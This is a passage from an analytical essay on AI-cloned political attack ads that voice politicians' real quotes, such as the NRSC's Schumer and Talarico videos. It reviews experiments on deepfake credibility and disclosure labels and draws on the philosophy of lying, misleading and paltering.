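An Austrian experiment, *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025), comes closer to separating the effect of the words from the effect of the technique. It showed each of 802 people one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The authentic post contained a clip from an interview about Christian values in Europe. The other three promoted the false claim that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One paired the unaltered clip with a false caption. The "cheapfake" spliced in audio from her other interviews, so that her real voice said Christian refugees were welcome. In the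 deepfake, a voice imitator said that Christian refugees were *particularly* welcome, and an app moved her lips to match.

| Post | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favors Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic clip | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Authentic clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake, with her real voice | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, with invented words | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

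All of the scores are averages on a scale from 1 to 7. (The paper prints the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but its overall average and the differences it reports between groups imply 2.73.)

People found the deepfake the least credible of the four posts, yet they rated von der Leyen's integrity lowest after watching it, about 0.3 standard deviations lower than after the authentic clip. Integrity scores did not differ significantly among the three misleading posts, so this is not evidence that the deepfake did more harm than the caption.

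Of the clips in this experiment, the cheapfake most resembles a deep-not-so-fake, because its makers also took words from one setting and put them in another. It left people at least as convinced of the false claim as the deepfake did. Its effect on her perceived integrity was between that of the authentic clip and that of the deepfake, and not significantly different from either. The experiment is therefore better evidence that recycled words can create a false belief than that they can damage a reputation.

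In an analysis that Weikmann and colleagues had not planned, people with stronger anti-immigration views judged von der Leyen more harshly after seeing the deepfake. They may have disliked that she seemed to welcome refugees of any religion, a reaction that a printed quote could also have produced.

These experiments suggest that a clone of a well-known politician makes an accurate quote slightly more damaging. The effect could be larger for a little-known candidate, or when the clone shows an attitude that the text lacks, like Schumer's apparent pleasure in the shutdown. None of the experiments changed only the attitude, so that last possibility is the least tested and, for these ads, the most important. Farid told Dale that even if Talarico's posts were real, seeing the candidate read them "lands differently", which is probably true, though nobody has measured the difference.

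### "Consistently effective"

A person familiar with the NRSC's thinking told Dale that AI was a "consistently effective" way to highlight what opponents had said. Dale's article gives no figures to support this, and "effective" could refer to getting attention or saving money as easily as to winning votes.

The NRSC has reasons to like AI ads even if they persuade nobody. Dale reported that the committee saw little downside to deepfakes, because outrage and news coverage draw more attention to the ad and its message. After the Schumer video, according to The Bulwark, the NRSC boasted to reporters that AI let it produce effective content faster and more cheaply. A campaign might sensibly use a clone that costs almost nothing to make, even if it does no more damage to the opponent than a narrator would.

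Most political consultants seem less impressed. In a 2026 survey by their professional association, 59% said they used AI at least weekly, but only 15% said that generating creative content had been a valuable use of it, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). The article speculates that sponsors make AI ads mainly to excite online influencers who already support them. An operative could fairly call such an ad effective if it brought in donations and followers, even if it didn't change any votes.

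Flugrath's evidence that the Schumer ad failed is no better. It comes from the NBC News poll in which more voters blamed Republicans than Democrats for the shutdown. Suppose one voter in ten had seen the video, and it persuaded 5% of them to blame Democrats instead of Republicans. That would be an impressive result for a free online ad, but it would move each side's total by only half a point. A poll of 1,000 people could not detect that change, because its margin of error is about three points.

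A larger poll would not solve the problem, because nobody knows what voters would have said if the NRSC had never released the video. Polling before and after the release wouldn't help much, since the shutdown itself was in the news every day. Comparing people who saw the ad with those who didn't wouldn't help much either, because people who follow the NRSC on X probably already blamed Democrats.

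Election results are even harder to interpret, because they reflect every ad in the race. In June 2026, for example, FiftyPlusOne reported that the pro-Trump group Citizens for Sanity had announced a six-figure ad buy in Texas. In the ad, an AI-generated Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about gender transitions for minors.

Campaigns can measure an ad's effect much better by showing it to a random part of a survey panel and comparing those people's answers with everyone else's. Many already test ads this way before paying for airtime. The NRSC has not released a test comparing a clone with a narrator reading the same quote, but if it has run one, it may know more about this question than any academic researcher.

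### Backlash against the sponsor

Even if a clone hurts its target, it could also reduce support for the sponsor. The closest thing to a public ad test from 2026 comes from the AAPC Foundation, the research arm of the American Association of Political Consultants. Its researchers added AI disclaimers to a range of real and fake videos. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that viewers became more skeptical of the message, even when the ad contained nothing made with AI.

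FiftyPlusOne takes this as a sign that AI attack ads may backfire, because a voter who distrusts an AI ad about Talarico's views may then doubt a more credible ad that makes the same claim. That risk is plausible, though odd for the NRSC, whose claims about what Talarico posted were true. But the researchers tested the disclaimer, not the synthetic speaker. Voters could trust an ad less because of its disclaimer, and the ad could still do more harm than a text version if the performance was damaging enough.

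Voters may also punish whoever paid for an ad, which is different from doubting its message. There is some evidence of this from 2024, when Scott Brennen of New York University studied how voters respond to AI labels. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) quotes the finding that "AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI." The NRSC is partly protected because it is not on any ballot. Voters who disliked its Platner ad would have had to blame Susan Collins, whose campaign had already said the ad was not hers.

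Polls suggest a larger penalty, though they probably exaggerate it. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in May, and 44.7% said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for materials like websites, ads and canvassing scripts. More than half of those said "much less likely". But saying this about an unnamed candidate is much easier than abandoning your own party's nominee over a video. The question also covers routine office work, so the answers are weak evidence about clones in particular.

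Some Republican operatives have also worried about a backlash, telling Axios in April that most voters can now tell what is real and that campaigns trying to mislead them risk annoying people who are tired of AI slop. Participants did badly in recent detection experiments, so the first claim is doubtful. But voters can still get annoyed once a reporter or an opponent tells them that a video is fake.

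Democrats tried to make sure that voters heard this. Shuham (2026) reports in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* that Republican candidates and groups accounted for 88% of the AI ad spending that the Wesleyan Media Project had counted by October. Democrats could therefore attack the technique without hurting many of their own ads. The National Democratic Training Committee had already been teaching campaigns not to make fake videos of opponents, in a course that more than 1,000 people had taken.

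In one ad, Talarico walks through a dim warehouse of television sets playing Republican attack ads and says he doesn't need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough." Another of his ads, about data centers, includes the line "Made by humans, not AI." Karthik Ganapathy, who co-founded a Democratic group that wants limits on AI, told Shuham that many Americans feel they are on the losing side of the technology. If so, an ad against AI may appeal to voters who worry about their jobs or insurance claims and have never thought about deepfakes.

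Shuham presents the strategy as a bet. Talarico's victory does not show that it worked, because a race result cannot isolate the effect of a response any more than that of an attack ad. The warehouse ad also answers invented claims better than real quotes. In it, Talarico says that he is not a member of the Chinese Communist Party and does not support sex change surgery for children. He could not have denied the posts in the NRSC's ad in the same way, because he had written them.

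## Does an "AI generated" label prevent a false impression?

A label as small as the NRSC's probably prevents few false impressions. Many viewers will miss it, and those who read it will learn that the NRSC used AI, but not whether Schumer or Talarico really said the words. Experiments also suggest that many people still rely on a video after learning it is fake.

### The labels on the Schumer and Talarico ads

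The NRSC put its labels in the bottom right corner of both videos. The details below come from NPR for the Schumer ad and Dale for the Talarico ad.

| Ad | Notice | Appearance | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schumer | "AI GENERATED" | Small, transparent watermark with the NRSC logo | During the fake footage |
| Schumer, on YouTube | "Altered or synthetic content" | YouTube's own notice, in addition to the watermark | Not reported |
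| Talarico | "AI GENERATED" | Small text above the NRSC logo | About three seconds, soon after the start |
| Talarico | "AI GENERATED" | Even smaller and fainter text | More than a minute, as the AI Talarico speaks |
| Talarico | "AI GENERATED" | Slightly larger and darker text again | The last five seconds |
| Talarico | "Dramatic reading" | Spoken by the narrator | Start and end |

The Talarico label is most readable for only about eight of the ad's 85 seconds. It is faintest while the AI Talarico is talking, which is when viewers form an impression of him. Anyone who scrolls away before the end sees the clearer version for about three seconds.

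Farid studies manipulated media for a living, but he told Dale that he "didn't notice" the label when he first looked at the video. He thought that an average person scrolling through X or YouTube would not notice it either. Five months earlier, he had told NPR that the watermark on the NRSC's Schumer ad was not "a particularly clear or obvious disclosure".

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, took a more favorable view. She told Dale that campaigns were starting to use synthetic media openly, "as long as viewers are told what they're seeing." The NRSC was less open with viewers than with reporters. Its press release for the Schumer ad mentioned both the AI and the disclaimer, but most viewers never read press releases.

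The narrator of the Talarico ad could have solved part of this problem by saying "an AI reading," which takes no longer to say than "dramatic reading." As it is, someone who listens without looking at the corner of the screen hears nothing about AI.

### How a label can fail

A label can correct a viewer's impression of a politician only if the viewer notices it, understands it, believes it and takes it into account. As a made-up example, suppose that half of an ad's viewers notice the label, three quarters of those understand it, three quarters of those believe it, and half of those take it into account. The label would then work for about 14% of the audience. Research suggests that each of these steps can fail.

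Viewers often don't notice the label. Brennen, who led New York University's 2024 study of AI labels, told Marketplace that many of his participants "didn't even notice the labels." Campaigns & Elections reported that many viewers in the AAPC Foundation's tests also missed the smaller notices. Both groups were watching ads for a study, so they probably watched more closely than people usually watch ads on their phones.

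Keeping a label on screen seems to help somewhat. TV Technology's *Study* describes tests of commercial video ads by the research company MediaScience. Viewers' awareness that AI had made the ad rose by 28% with a label in the first three seconds and by 36% with a continuous label. An icon was the least effective of the four kinds of label. On this evidence, the NRSC was right to keep its label up for nearly the whole ad, but making the text so faint lost some of the benefit.

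The label's wording affects the second step. Brennen's team tested labels that two states require. Michigan's describes a video as "manipulated by technical means" and as showing "speech or conduct that did not occur". Florida's attributes all or part of the video to "generative artificial intelligence". When the researchers asked which technologies might have produced the ads, people generally assumed AI only if the label mentioned it. Those who had seen Michigan's label, or no label, generally chose things like video editing.

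### What "AI generated" leaves open

The NRSC's label on the Schumer ad mentions AI, but viewers can't tell from it whether AI produced the words, the delivery or both. Some will assume that AI merely touched up a real interview, and go on believing that Schumer grinned as he spoke. Others will assume that the NRSC made up the quote.

The second mistake is quite reasonable. Collins's campaign also put a disclaimer on its Ossoff video, and Ossoff had never said those words. A voter who has learned from such ads that "AI" means an invented script would wrongly conclude that Schumer never said his words either. This mistake hurts the NRSC, which wants voters to know that Schumer did say them, so the committee has a selfish reason to want a more precise label.

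YouTube's notice on the Schumer ad is a little better. It reads "Sound or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated," which at least tells viewers that the sound or picture was altered. But viewers could take "edited" to mean that the ad started from a real recording of Schumer saying the line.

Labels written for invented scenes would make things worse on ads that use real quotes. In the Texas Republican primary, Paxton's campaign ran an ad in which a fake Senator John Cornyn dances with a Democratic congresswoman. According to Dale, small text at the end described some of the video as AI "satire that does not represent real events." That label is accurate for the dancing. On the Schumer ad, it would be accurate for the grin, but many viewers would take it to mean that he never made the remark. Michigan's phrase about speech that "did not occur" has the same problem.

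One sentence is enough to separate the words from the delivery. PolitiFact did it for the Talarico ad, writing that the posts on X are real, "but the clips of Talarico reading them are not." A label for the Schumer ad could read:

> Real quote (Punchbowl News, Oct. 9, 2025). Fake footage: his voice and expression are AI inventions.

This label is 16 words long, so most people could read it in about four seconds, and a narrator could read it aloud. It also gives viewers enough information to find the rest of Schumer's answer. The Talarico ad would need a second label, such as "Not a quote," during each of the six added remarks. Otherwise the words "real quote" would seem to apply to added remarks such as "So true, so true."

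Nobody seems to have tested a label like this. The words "real quote" could easily help the sponsor, because some viewers would take them as an assurance that the whole ad was fair. Viewers also wouldn't learn from the label what the sponsor had left out, such as the mass shootings that prompted Talarico's posts about radicalized white men.

### Relying on a video after a warning

Three experiments by psychologists at the University of Bristol examined the last two steps, believing a label and using it. Clark and Lewandowsky reported them in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, published in *Communications Psychology* in January 2026. They showed people a video in which someone seems to confess. In the first two experiments, a fictional local official named John Carter, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. In the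 third, a fictional vegan influencer named Amelia Palmer confesses to eating meat.

Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video." Others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and others got no warning. A control group watched the bribery video with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words. The table shows how many people in each group thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

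| What participants saw | Experiment 1 (175 people) | Experiment 2 (275 people) | Experiment 3 (223 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | Not tested | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | Not tested | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real video, no warning | Not tested | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real video, specific warning | Not tested | 65.8% | 78.9% |
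| Confession covered by noise | 12.0% | 10.4% | Not tested |

The specific warning clearly helped, but about half of the people who received it still relied on the deepfake. Some of them didn't believe the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at warned participants who agreed that the video was fake. In the three experiments, 53.8%, 44.7% and 50.0% of these participants still based a guilty verdict on it. The first experiment also asked whether Carter was suitable for a public position, which is close to what an attack ad is meant to influence. People who had read the warning rated him clearly less suitable than the control group did.

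These were favorable conditions for a warning. It came before the video, was plainly worded, and explained what a deepfake is. Viewers didn't have to notice it in a corner of the screen. The NRSC's labels would presumably be less effective.

The experiments also show why people may not believe an accurate label. Between 60% and 82% of those who got the specific warning with a deepfake agreed that the video was fake. More of them explained this by pointing to something in the video, such as a visual defect, than by pointing to the warning. In the third experiment, which used generative AI instead of a face swap, 80% mentioned the video and 20% the warning. As the software improves, viewers who look for defects to check a label will find fewer of them, and may decide that the label is wrong.

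Clark and Lewandowsky point out an important weakness in their design. Carter and Palmer were characters in a fictional story, and the deepfake was a fiction inside it, so some participants may have answered according to the plot, the way someone who has watched a crime film will say that the villain did it. The researchers cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested confusion about the fiction.

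The percentages are probably higher than they would be for ads about well-known politicians. Participants knew almost nothing about Carter except what they saw in the video, whereas most voters know other things about Schumer. But a fact-check did not repair the damage that deepfakes did to the reputations of Pelosi and Buma, who are real politicians.

A stronger warning may not help. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* used a deepfake in which a supposed witness accuses someone else of a crime. Giving viewers extra reasons to distrust the witness did not make the warning more effective.

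In the Bristol experiments, the right response to a deepfake was to ignore the whole confession. Viewers of the Schumer ad have a harder task, because they should accept the six words as real but ignore the grin. The results for the real bribery video suggest that a blunt warning would discourage some people from believing accurate words. Of those who watched it without a warning, 89.7% relied on the confession, compared with 65.8% of those who had wrongly been told it was fake. The equivalent drop in the third experiment was small and could have been due to chance.

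### Labels that hurt the sponsor

The AAPC Foundation and New York University mainly studied how a label affects the candidate behind an ad, rather than whether it prevents a false impression. Both found that a label can hurt the candidate.

The AAPC Foundation made a mock ad for a mayoral election in which a candidate promotes himself and criticizes his opponent. One version used no AI. The other had the same script, but AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different people watched each version with or without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence," and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

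According to Campaigns & Elections, approval of the message "declined sharply" as soon as viewers saw the notice. They also paid closer attention to the ad, which made them more critical of it. Even the version without AI lost trust. Larger type measurably reduced trust. The notice also reduced trust more among people less familiar with technology than among people who knew it well. The Campaign Trend Podcast describes these less familiar voters as the group that disclaimers help least.

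Campaigns & Elections describes the decline as sharp but does not give its size or the number of participants. The foundation also belongs to an association of consultants who would have to put these notices on their ads, and the association's advocacy director presented the study as a warning to policymakers. The AAPC Foundation's session description, *Disclosed But Not Understood* (2026), nevertheless acknowledges that voters sometimes don't see disclaimers at all.

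These results give sponsors a reason to prefer small labels. A large notice informs more viewers and reduces trust in the sponsor more, while a small one still satisfies critics who ask whether the ad has a label. No one has shown that the NRSC chose its faint text for this reason, but it had an incentive to.

Brennen's team at NYU showed participants two ads for invented candidates in county commission races, with the Michigan label, the Florida label or neither. Some candidates seemed Republican, some seemed Democratic and some had no clear party. About 1,000 people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. They rated the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness and the ad's accuracy, and said whether they would share, like or flag it.

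The labels had small effects. People gave lower ratings to candidates from their own party or with no party, but not to candidates from the other party. Brennen thought this was because they already had a low opinion of the other side. Losing goodwill among its own supporters could still matter to a campaign, since ads can affect donations and turnout even when they don't change anyone's vote.

When attack ads had no label, people rated the attacker and the target about equally. Adding a label significantly lowered ratings of the attacker but did not change opinions of the target, the result that surprised Brennen most. A label on the Schumer ad might similarly reduce trust in the NRSC somewhat without helping Schumer. But the near-equal ratings suggest that the unlabeled ads had done the target little harm, so the label had little to undo. The study is therefore better evidence that labels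 hurt sponsors than that they fail to protect targets.

### Why the studies disagree

The commercial ads MediaScience tested performed just as well with an AI label as without one, by every measure it used. But *Disclaimer! This content is AI-generated*, an experiment with 304 people, found that disclosing AI in an ad reduced trust in both the ad and the organization behind it. It also found weaker evidence that thinking about the ad's persuasive purpose seemed to increase trust for some participants.

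The type of ad may explain part of the conflict. MediaScience tested well-made commercials, and a shopper has little reason to mind an AI-generated kitchen in a soup ad, but a voter may mind much more if AI generated a candidate's face. The AAPC Foundation's notice also included the word "manipulated," which sounds like an accusation.

The studies also measured different things. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues with 1,601 Americans. Participants read a short argument about a policy, such as paying college athletes. The researchers attributed the argument to an AI model or a human expert, or gave no author. The arguments moved support by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The label did not significantly change this effect, although 92% of participants said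 they believed the label.

An argument for paying college athletes is equally good or bad whoever wrote it, so a reader can believe the label and sensibly ignore it. But a fake confession is worthless as evidence. The drop in the Bristol experiments from nearly 90% of viewers to about half shows that people partly understood this.

A deep-not-so-fake combines the two cases. As with the policy argument, AI's involvement gives viewers no reason to discount Schumer's quote, but they should discount his grin completely, as they should the fake confession. The "AI GENERATED" label doesn't help them treat the quote and the grin differently.

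Clark and Lewandowsky cite a 2025 paper by Chloe Wittenberg and others, *Labeling AI-generated media online*, in which "AI-generated" labels reduced belief in online content but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it. The same effect on a political ad would be acceptable to a committee that wants attention.

### How many AI ads had no label

The NRSC labeled its ads, which most sponsors did not do. The Wesleyan Media Project's successive counts show that the share of AI ads that were labeled fell during 2026. The project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* provides the May figures, its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) provides the September figures, and Greenwood provides the October figures.

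| Count | AI ads found | Share with an AI label | Labeled ads (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | 48% | 16 |
| Early September | 164 | 31% | 51 |
| Through October 11 | 220 | 27% | 59 |

If the project did not reclassify any earlier ads, only eight or nine of the 56 ads it added after early September had a label. In September, unlabeled ads accounted for 78% of the spending, or roughly $550,000 per ad, compared with roughly $350,000 per labeled ad.

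Some of the decline probably reflects a change in the search. In May the project's staff were watching for deepfakes, but by September they were also looking for other AI visuals, and a sponsor may see less need to label an AI-generated background than a deepfake of a senator. But the project finds some ads by searching for AI labels, so it is more likely to miss unlabeled ones, and the true labeled share could well be below 27%. Goldin (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, that state laws had not solved the problem by late September.

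Many consultants think disclosure matters ethically. In the 2026 survey by their association, 20% of Republican consultants thought it ethical to produce a whole ad with AI without telling the public, and 68% thought it ethical if the campaign disclosed it, according to FiftyPlusOne. Among Democratic consultants, the share rose from 11% to 56% with disclosure. The article does not mention any question about how visible the disclosure should be.

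Campaigns' ordinary posts seem to carry even fewer labels than their ads. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected material from candidates who ran for office between 2023 and 2025. They used an AI model to flag images that looked AI-generated, then checked 505 of the flagged posts on X by hand. None carried a disclosure from either the candidate or the platform.

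Many of those posts may have had nothing to disclose. When Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their model on 340 images, half of them AI-generated, it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the images that weren't. It flagged only 6.1% of the candidates' images on X, so a large share of those flags could be false alarms. The researchers also searched the text of thousands of campaign web pages and found one AI disclosure. It read "this website contains content created with artificial intelligence," without specifying which content.

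## Can an ad deceive if every quoted word is real?

Yes, because an accurate quote shows only that the politician said or wrote those words. People who watch him speak them will usually also form beliefs about where he said them, how he felt, and whether he still feels that way, and a campaign can mislead them about all of this without misquoting him.

### The case for the ads

The best defense of these ads begins with the quotes, which were already public. Schumer gave his to a news outlet and Talarico published his under his own name, so neither can complain that a private remark was exposed. Voters have a legitimate interest in what politicians say, but few will ever read a state legislator's posts from 2021 or Punchbowl News, which caters mainly to people who work in politics. A short video may be the only way most voters hear about these statements.

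Campaigns have also dramatized their opponents' quotes for decades, with scary narrators and, as Gizmodo noted, red text on the screen. Viewers don't mistake the narrator's tone for the politician's. A defender could say that the AI Schumer video dramatizes quotes in the same way with newer technology, and that the NRSC labeled it. According to Gizmodo, savvy internet users probably wouldn't mistake the video for a news clip, because its blurred background and cinematic look made it resemble a hastily animated stock photo.

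Voters' limited time is a good reason to quote politicians in ads, but not to clone them. Viewers would have learned just as much about what Talarico wrote if an ordinary narrator had read his posts.

### The case against

Farid made roughly this objection to the Schumer ad. He told NPR that the NRSC could have put the quote over a picture of Schumer, "as is often done," and that nobody could reasonably argue that a deepfake was the same thing. He later told Dale that showing Talarico reading his tweets could "reasonably be categorized as deceptive" even if the tweets were real.

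Magalhaes, a consultant, objected at the Reed Awards that people in older clips had at least spoken the words. "I think there's something being lost there," Magalhaes added, according to Campaigns & Elections.

A real recording, even a badly edited one, gives some evidence of how a person behaved. An editor who wants to show Schumer grinning has to find footage of him grinning, and Schumer's staff can then point out that he was grinning at something else. The grin in the NRSC's video is AI-generated, so it gives no evidence of how he behaved.

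This objection is strongest when applied to viewers' beliefs about the performance and much weaker when applied to their beliefs about the quote.

### What a viewer might believe

| Belief | Schumer ad | Talarico ad |
|---|---|---|
| He expressed these words | True | True of the five passages from his posts |
| He said them aloud on camera, as shown | False | False, though he had said "God is non-binary" aloud in the Texas House |
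| He said them in this manner | Unknown, because Punchbowl published only text | False, because he wrote them as posts |
| He holds this attitude now | True that he thought the shutdown was helping his party; unknown whether he enjoyed it | True of the general principles; probably false of the delight in his wording |
| He made the added remarks | The ad has none | False |

When the NRSC says that these are the politician's own words, it is defending only the first belief. That defense succeeds for both ads.

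Schumer presumably said the line to a reporter, but his manner is unknown. If a recording showed him grinning, the AI version would turn out to be roughly accurate, but only by luck, since the NRSC has never pointed to any evidence of how he looked. The AI version of Talarico's posts cannot be accurate in this way, because there was no original reading for it to match.

Gizmodo quotes another line from the Punchbowl interview that helps clarify Schumer's attitude. He said that "every day we're getting better and better as the message sinks in." He seems to have meant that voters were coming around to the Democrats' argument about health care, not that he was enjoying the shutdown.

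Timing matters more for Talarico, whose posts were years old, than for Schumer. The NRSC released the Schumer ad eight days after his interview, during the same shutdown, so he had little time to change his mind.

Not everyone will form all five beliefs. A viewer who reads and understands the AI label will probably reject the idea that a camera filmed the scene. The belief about attitude is harder to dispel, because people can know that a scene is staged and still think it shows the man's real attitude. Cailin O'Connor, who studies knowledge and belief at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people who see a public figure do something bad in a video may keep their negative feelings even after recognizing the video as synthetic (Walker, 2026, *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*).

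### Lying and misleading

Philosophers have long distinguished lying from misleading people with the truth. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, a talk for statisticians, the philosopher of language Jennifer Saul (2021) defines lying as knowingly saying something false in order to deceive, and deliberately misleading as saying something true in order to lead the audience to a false belief. She says she could lie by telling people she is an expert on statistics, or mislead them by truthfully mentioning that she has appeared on a United Nations statistical panel.

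Saul defines lying more strictly in her book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*. Leaving aside slips of the tongue and figures of speech such as irony, people lie if they say something they believe to be false in a setting where they vouch for its truth. A well-known test case is President Bill Clinton's statement in January 1998 that "there is no improper relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The relationship had ended months earlier, so the sentence was true in the present tense, but many listeners took him to mean that there had never been one.

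By this standard, the Schumer ad contains no lie about the quote. The NRSC does not state in the ad that Schumer grinned when he spoke to Punchbowl, so viewers have to infer that from the picture. The ad could still mislead them, just as Clinton's sentence misled people without containing a lie.

The Talarico ad comes closer to a lie. Its narrator promises a reading of Talarico's "most memorable tweets," and the AI Talarico then makes six remarks the real Talarico never tweeted. A defender could reply that performers often chat between readings, so the narrator's promise covered only the tweets. That would be fair if viewers knew the performer wasn't Talarico.

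Deliberate misleading requires intent, which is hard to prove from outside the committee. The labels are evidence against intent, though their faintness makes it more plausible. But Saul also describes *negligent misleading*, which is making a claim that is likely to mislead without taking enough care to prevent it. The NRSC showed a lifelike fake of a candidate with a label that Farid missed on first viewing, so it would have trouble defending itself even against this less serious charge.

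Saul argues that misleading people is, in general, just as bad as lying to them. One argument against her, which the philosopher Jonathan Adler finds in Kant, is that people are responsible for the conclusions they draw, so a liar would be fully responsible for the victim's false belief and a misleader only partly. Saul answers by comparing two mugging victims, one careful and one who wanders through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on display. The second victim's carelessness helped bring about the crime, but it doesn't make the mugger any less guilty.

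A reviewer of Saul's book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* found the comparison unsettling because a mugging victim is passive, whereas a person who is misled has to form the false belief and so plays a bigger part in the outcome. This is a reasonable objection to her treatment of Clinton, whose listeners had to overlook a verb tense, but it is less convincing for a video. Viewers of the Schumer ad see him grin instead of inferring it from a carefully worded sentence, so believing that he grinned takes about as much reasoning as believing a lie.

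Other philosophers disagree with Saul. Webber (2023) thinks we should generally treat lying as worse than misleading. Clea Rees has argued that misleading is generally worse, because the misleader exploits the hearer's trust in what the speaker implies as well as in what the speaker says. Saul also accepts that lying is worse in some settings, including court testimony and political interviews. But all three count misleading as deception, and they disagree about how much blame a misleader deserves. So the reply that every word is real answers an accusation of lying, and someone can accept it and still say that the ad deceives.

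### An experiment on misleading with the truth

*Paltering* means actively using true statements to create a false impression. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, tested how well it works in a face-to-face negotiation. In their study, 80 students each played the owner of a property and negotiated with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers.

The land was worth $36 million to $44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial use, which is what the buyer planned. The sellers knew only that the buyer's firm built homes, and the researchers prompted them to ask whether the plan was commercial. Some buyers told the truth, others lied that the plan was residential, and the rest paltered with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

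| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

The palter misled almost as many sellers as the lie did, and it cost them about $7 million compared with the truth. None of the differences between the palter and the lie was statistically significant, but with only 80 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

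The experiment also doesn't show that the palter caused all of the false beliefs. The sellers already knew that the firm built homes, so many might have guessed wrong anyway, and there was no comparison group that received no answer. Political ads often build on existing beliefs too. For example, a voter who already considers Schumer smug needs little persuading that he grinned.

Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, was later accused of falsifying data in other studies, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, part of a project in which Gino's co-authors reported who collected their data, three of the other four authors said she did not collect the data for this experiment, and the fourth did not know. The same three said she was involved in collecting data for the paper's survey of 184 executives about their own paltering, so that survey deserves more caution.

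Another experiment in the paper may help explain why a committee would be so comfortable with its defense. The researchers asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start. Some could either tell the buyer the truth or lie, while others could either tell the truth or palter, which means misleading someone with true statements. A lie gave them an 80% chance of a bonus and a palter only 60%, yet 71% chose to mislead when they could palter, compared with 55% when they had to lie. They also considered paltering much more ethical. In later experiments, Rogers and colleagues found that people who palter judge their behavior less harshly than their targets do, because they focus on having told the truth while their targets focus on having been misled. The NRSC's staff may well believe that they did nothing dishonest, and Talarico's campaign may be equally sincere in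 believing that they did.

### The "welcome mat" quote

The clearest case of paltering (misleading with true statements) in the Texas race used a real clip, not an AI clone. On May 27, 2026, the day after he won the Republican runoff, Paxton posted an ad in which Talarico says the southern border should be like a front porch, with "a giant welcome mat out front." The on-screen text read, "'A welcome mat,' not a border wall."

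The ad's clip of James Talarico, taken from a January debate, stopped in the middle of a sentence. He went on to say "and a lock on the door," and then that the country could "keep out people who mean to do us harm." PolitiFact rated the ad's claim Mostly False (Tuquero, 2026, *Did James Talarico say US border should have 'a giant welcome mat'?*).

Talarico had said these words on camera, just as the ad showed, and he still held the view he was expressing, but the ad gave viewers a false idea of that view. In her talk, Saul calls this third-party misuse. Her example is a health official who explains in an interview that case numbers are falling because of a shortage of tests. Somebody edits out the explanation, and the interview goes viral.

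Talarico complained that Republicans "cut it right before I say 'lock on the door,'" according to Fox News. At the end of October, five months after PolitiFact's article, Lead Stories' *Post OMITS 'Lock On The Door' From James Talarico's 'Welcome Mat'* (2026) checked another viral post that still left out the phrase.

Paxton's ad is a problem for Magalhaes's argument because it used a real recording of Talarico and was still dishonest. It arguably misled voters more about policy than the NRSC's clone of Schumer did, since Schumer did think the shutdown was going well for his party, whereas Talarico did not want an unlocked border. Fair critics of deep-not-so-fakes have to admit that some ads without AI are worse.

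Even so, Paxton's ad is easier to check. Anyone who doubts it can find the full debate recording, hear the missing words a second later, and confirm what Talarico said and how he said it. Viewers have no such recording to check the AI Schumer's grin against.

A group can also combine the two methods. In June, Citizens for Sanity, which made the singing Talarico ad, released another in which an AI-generated Talarico sweeps the ground in front of a border fence and rolls out a mat reading "Everybody is welcome," while men with tattoos and guns cheer. The group's AI ads about him got roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, according to Tuquero's *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (2026). The ad leaves out the lock, as Paxton's did, and also invents a slogan that contradicts the rest of Talarico's sentence. Most viewers would recognize the scene as a caricature, so they are more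 likely to believe that he wants this than that he did it.

### Whose smirk is it?

The argument that campaigns have always dramatized quotes has a deeper version. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in *Quotations as Demonstrations* (1990) that quoting somebody is a kind of performance. A person who quotes a friend in conversation acts out some parts of what the friend did and leaves out the rest, and listeners understand this.

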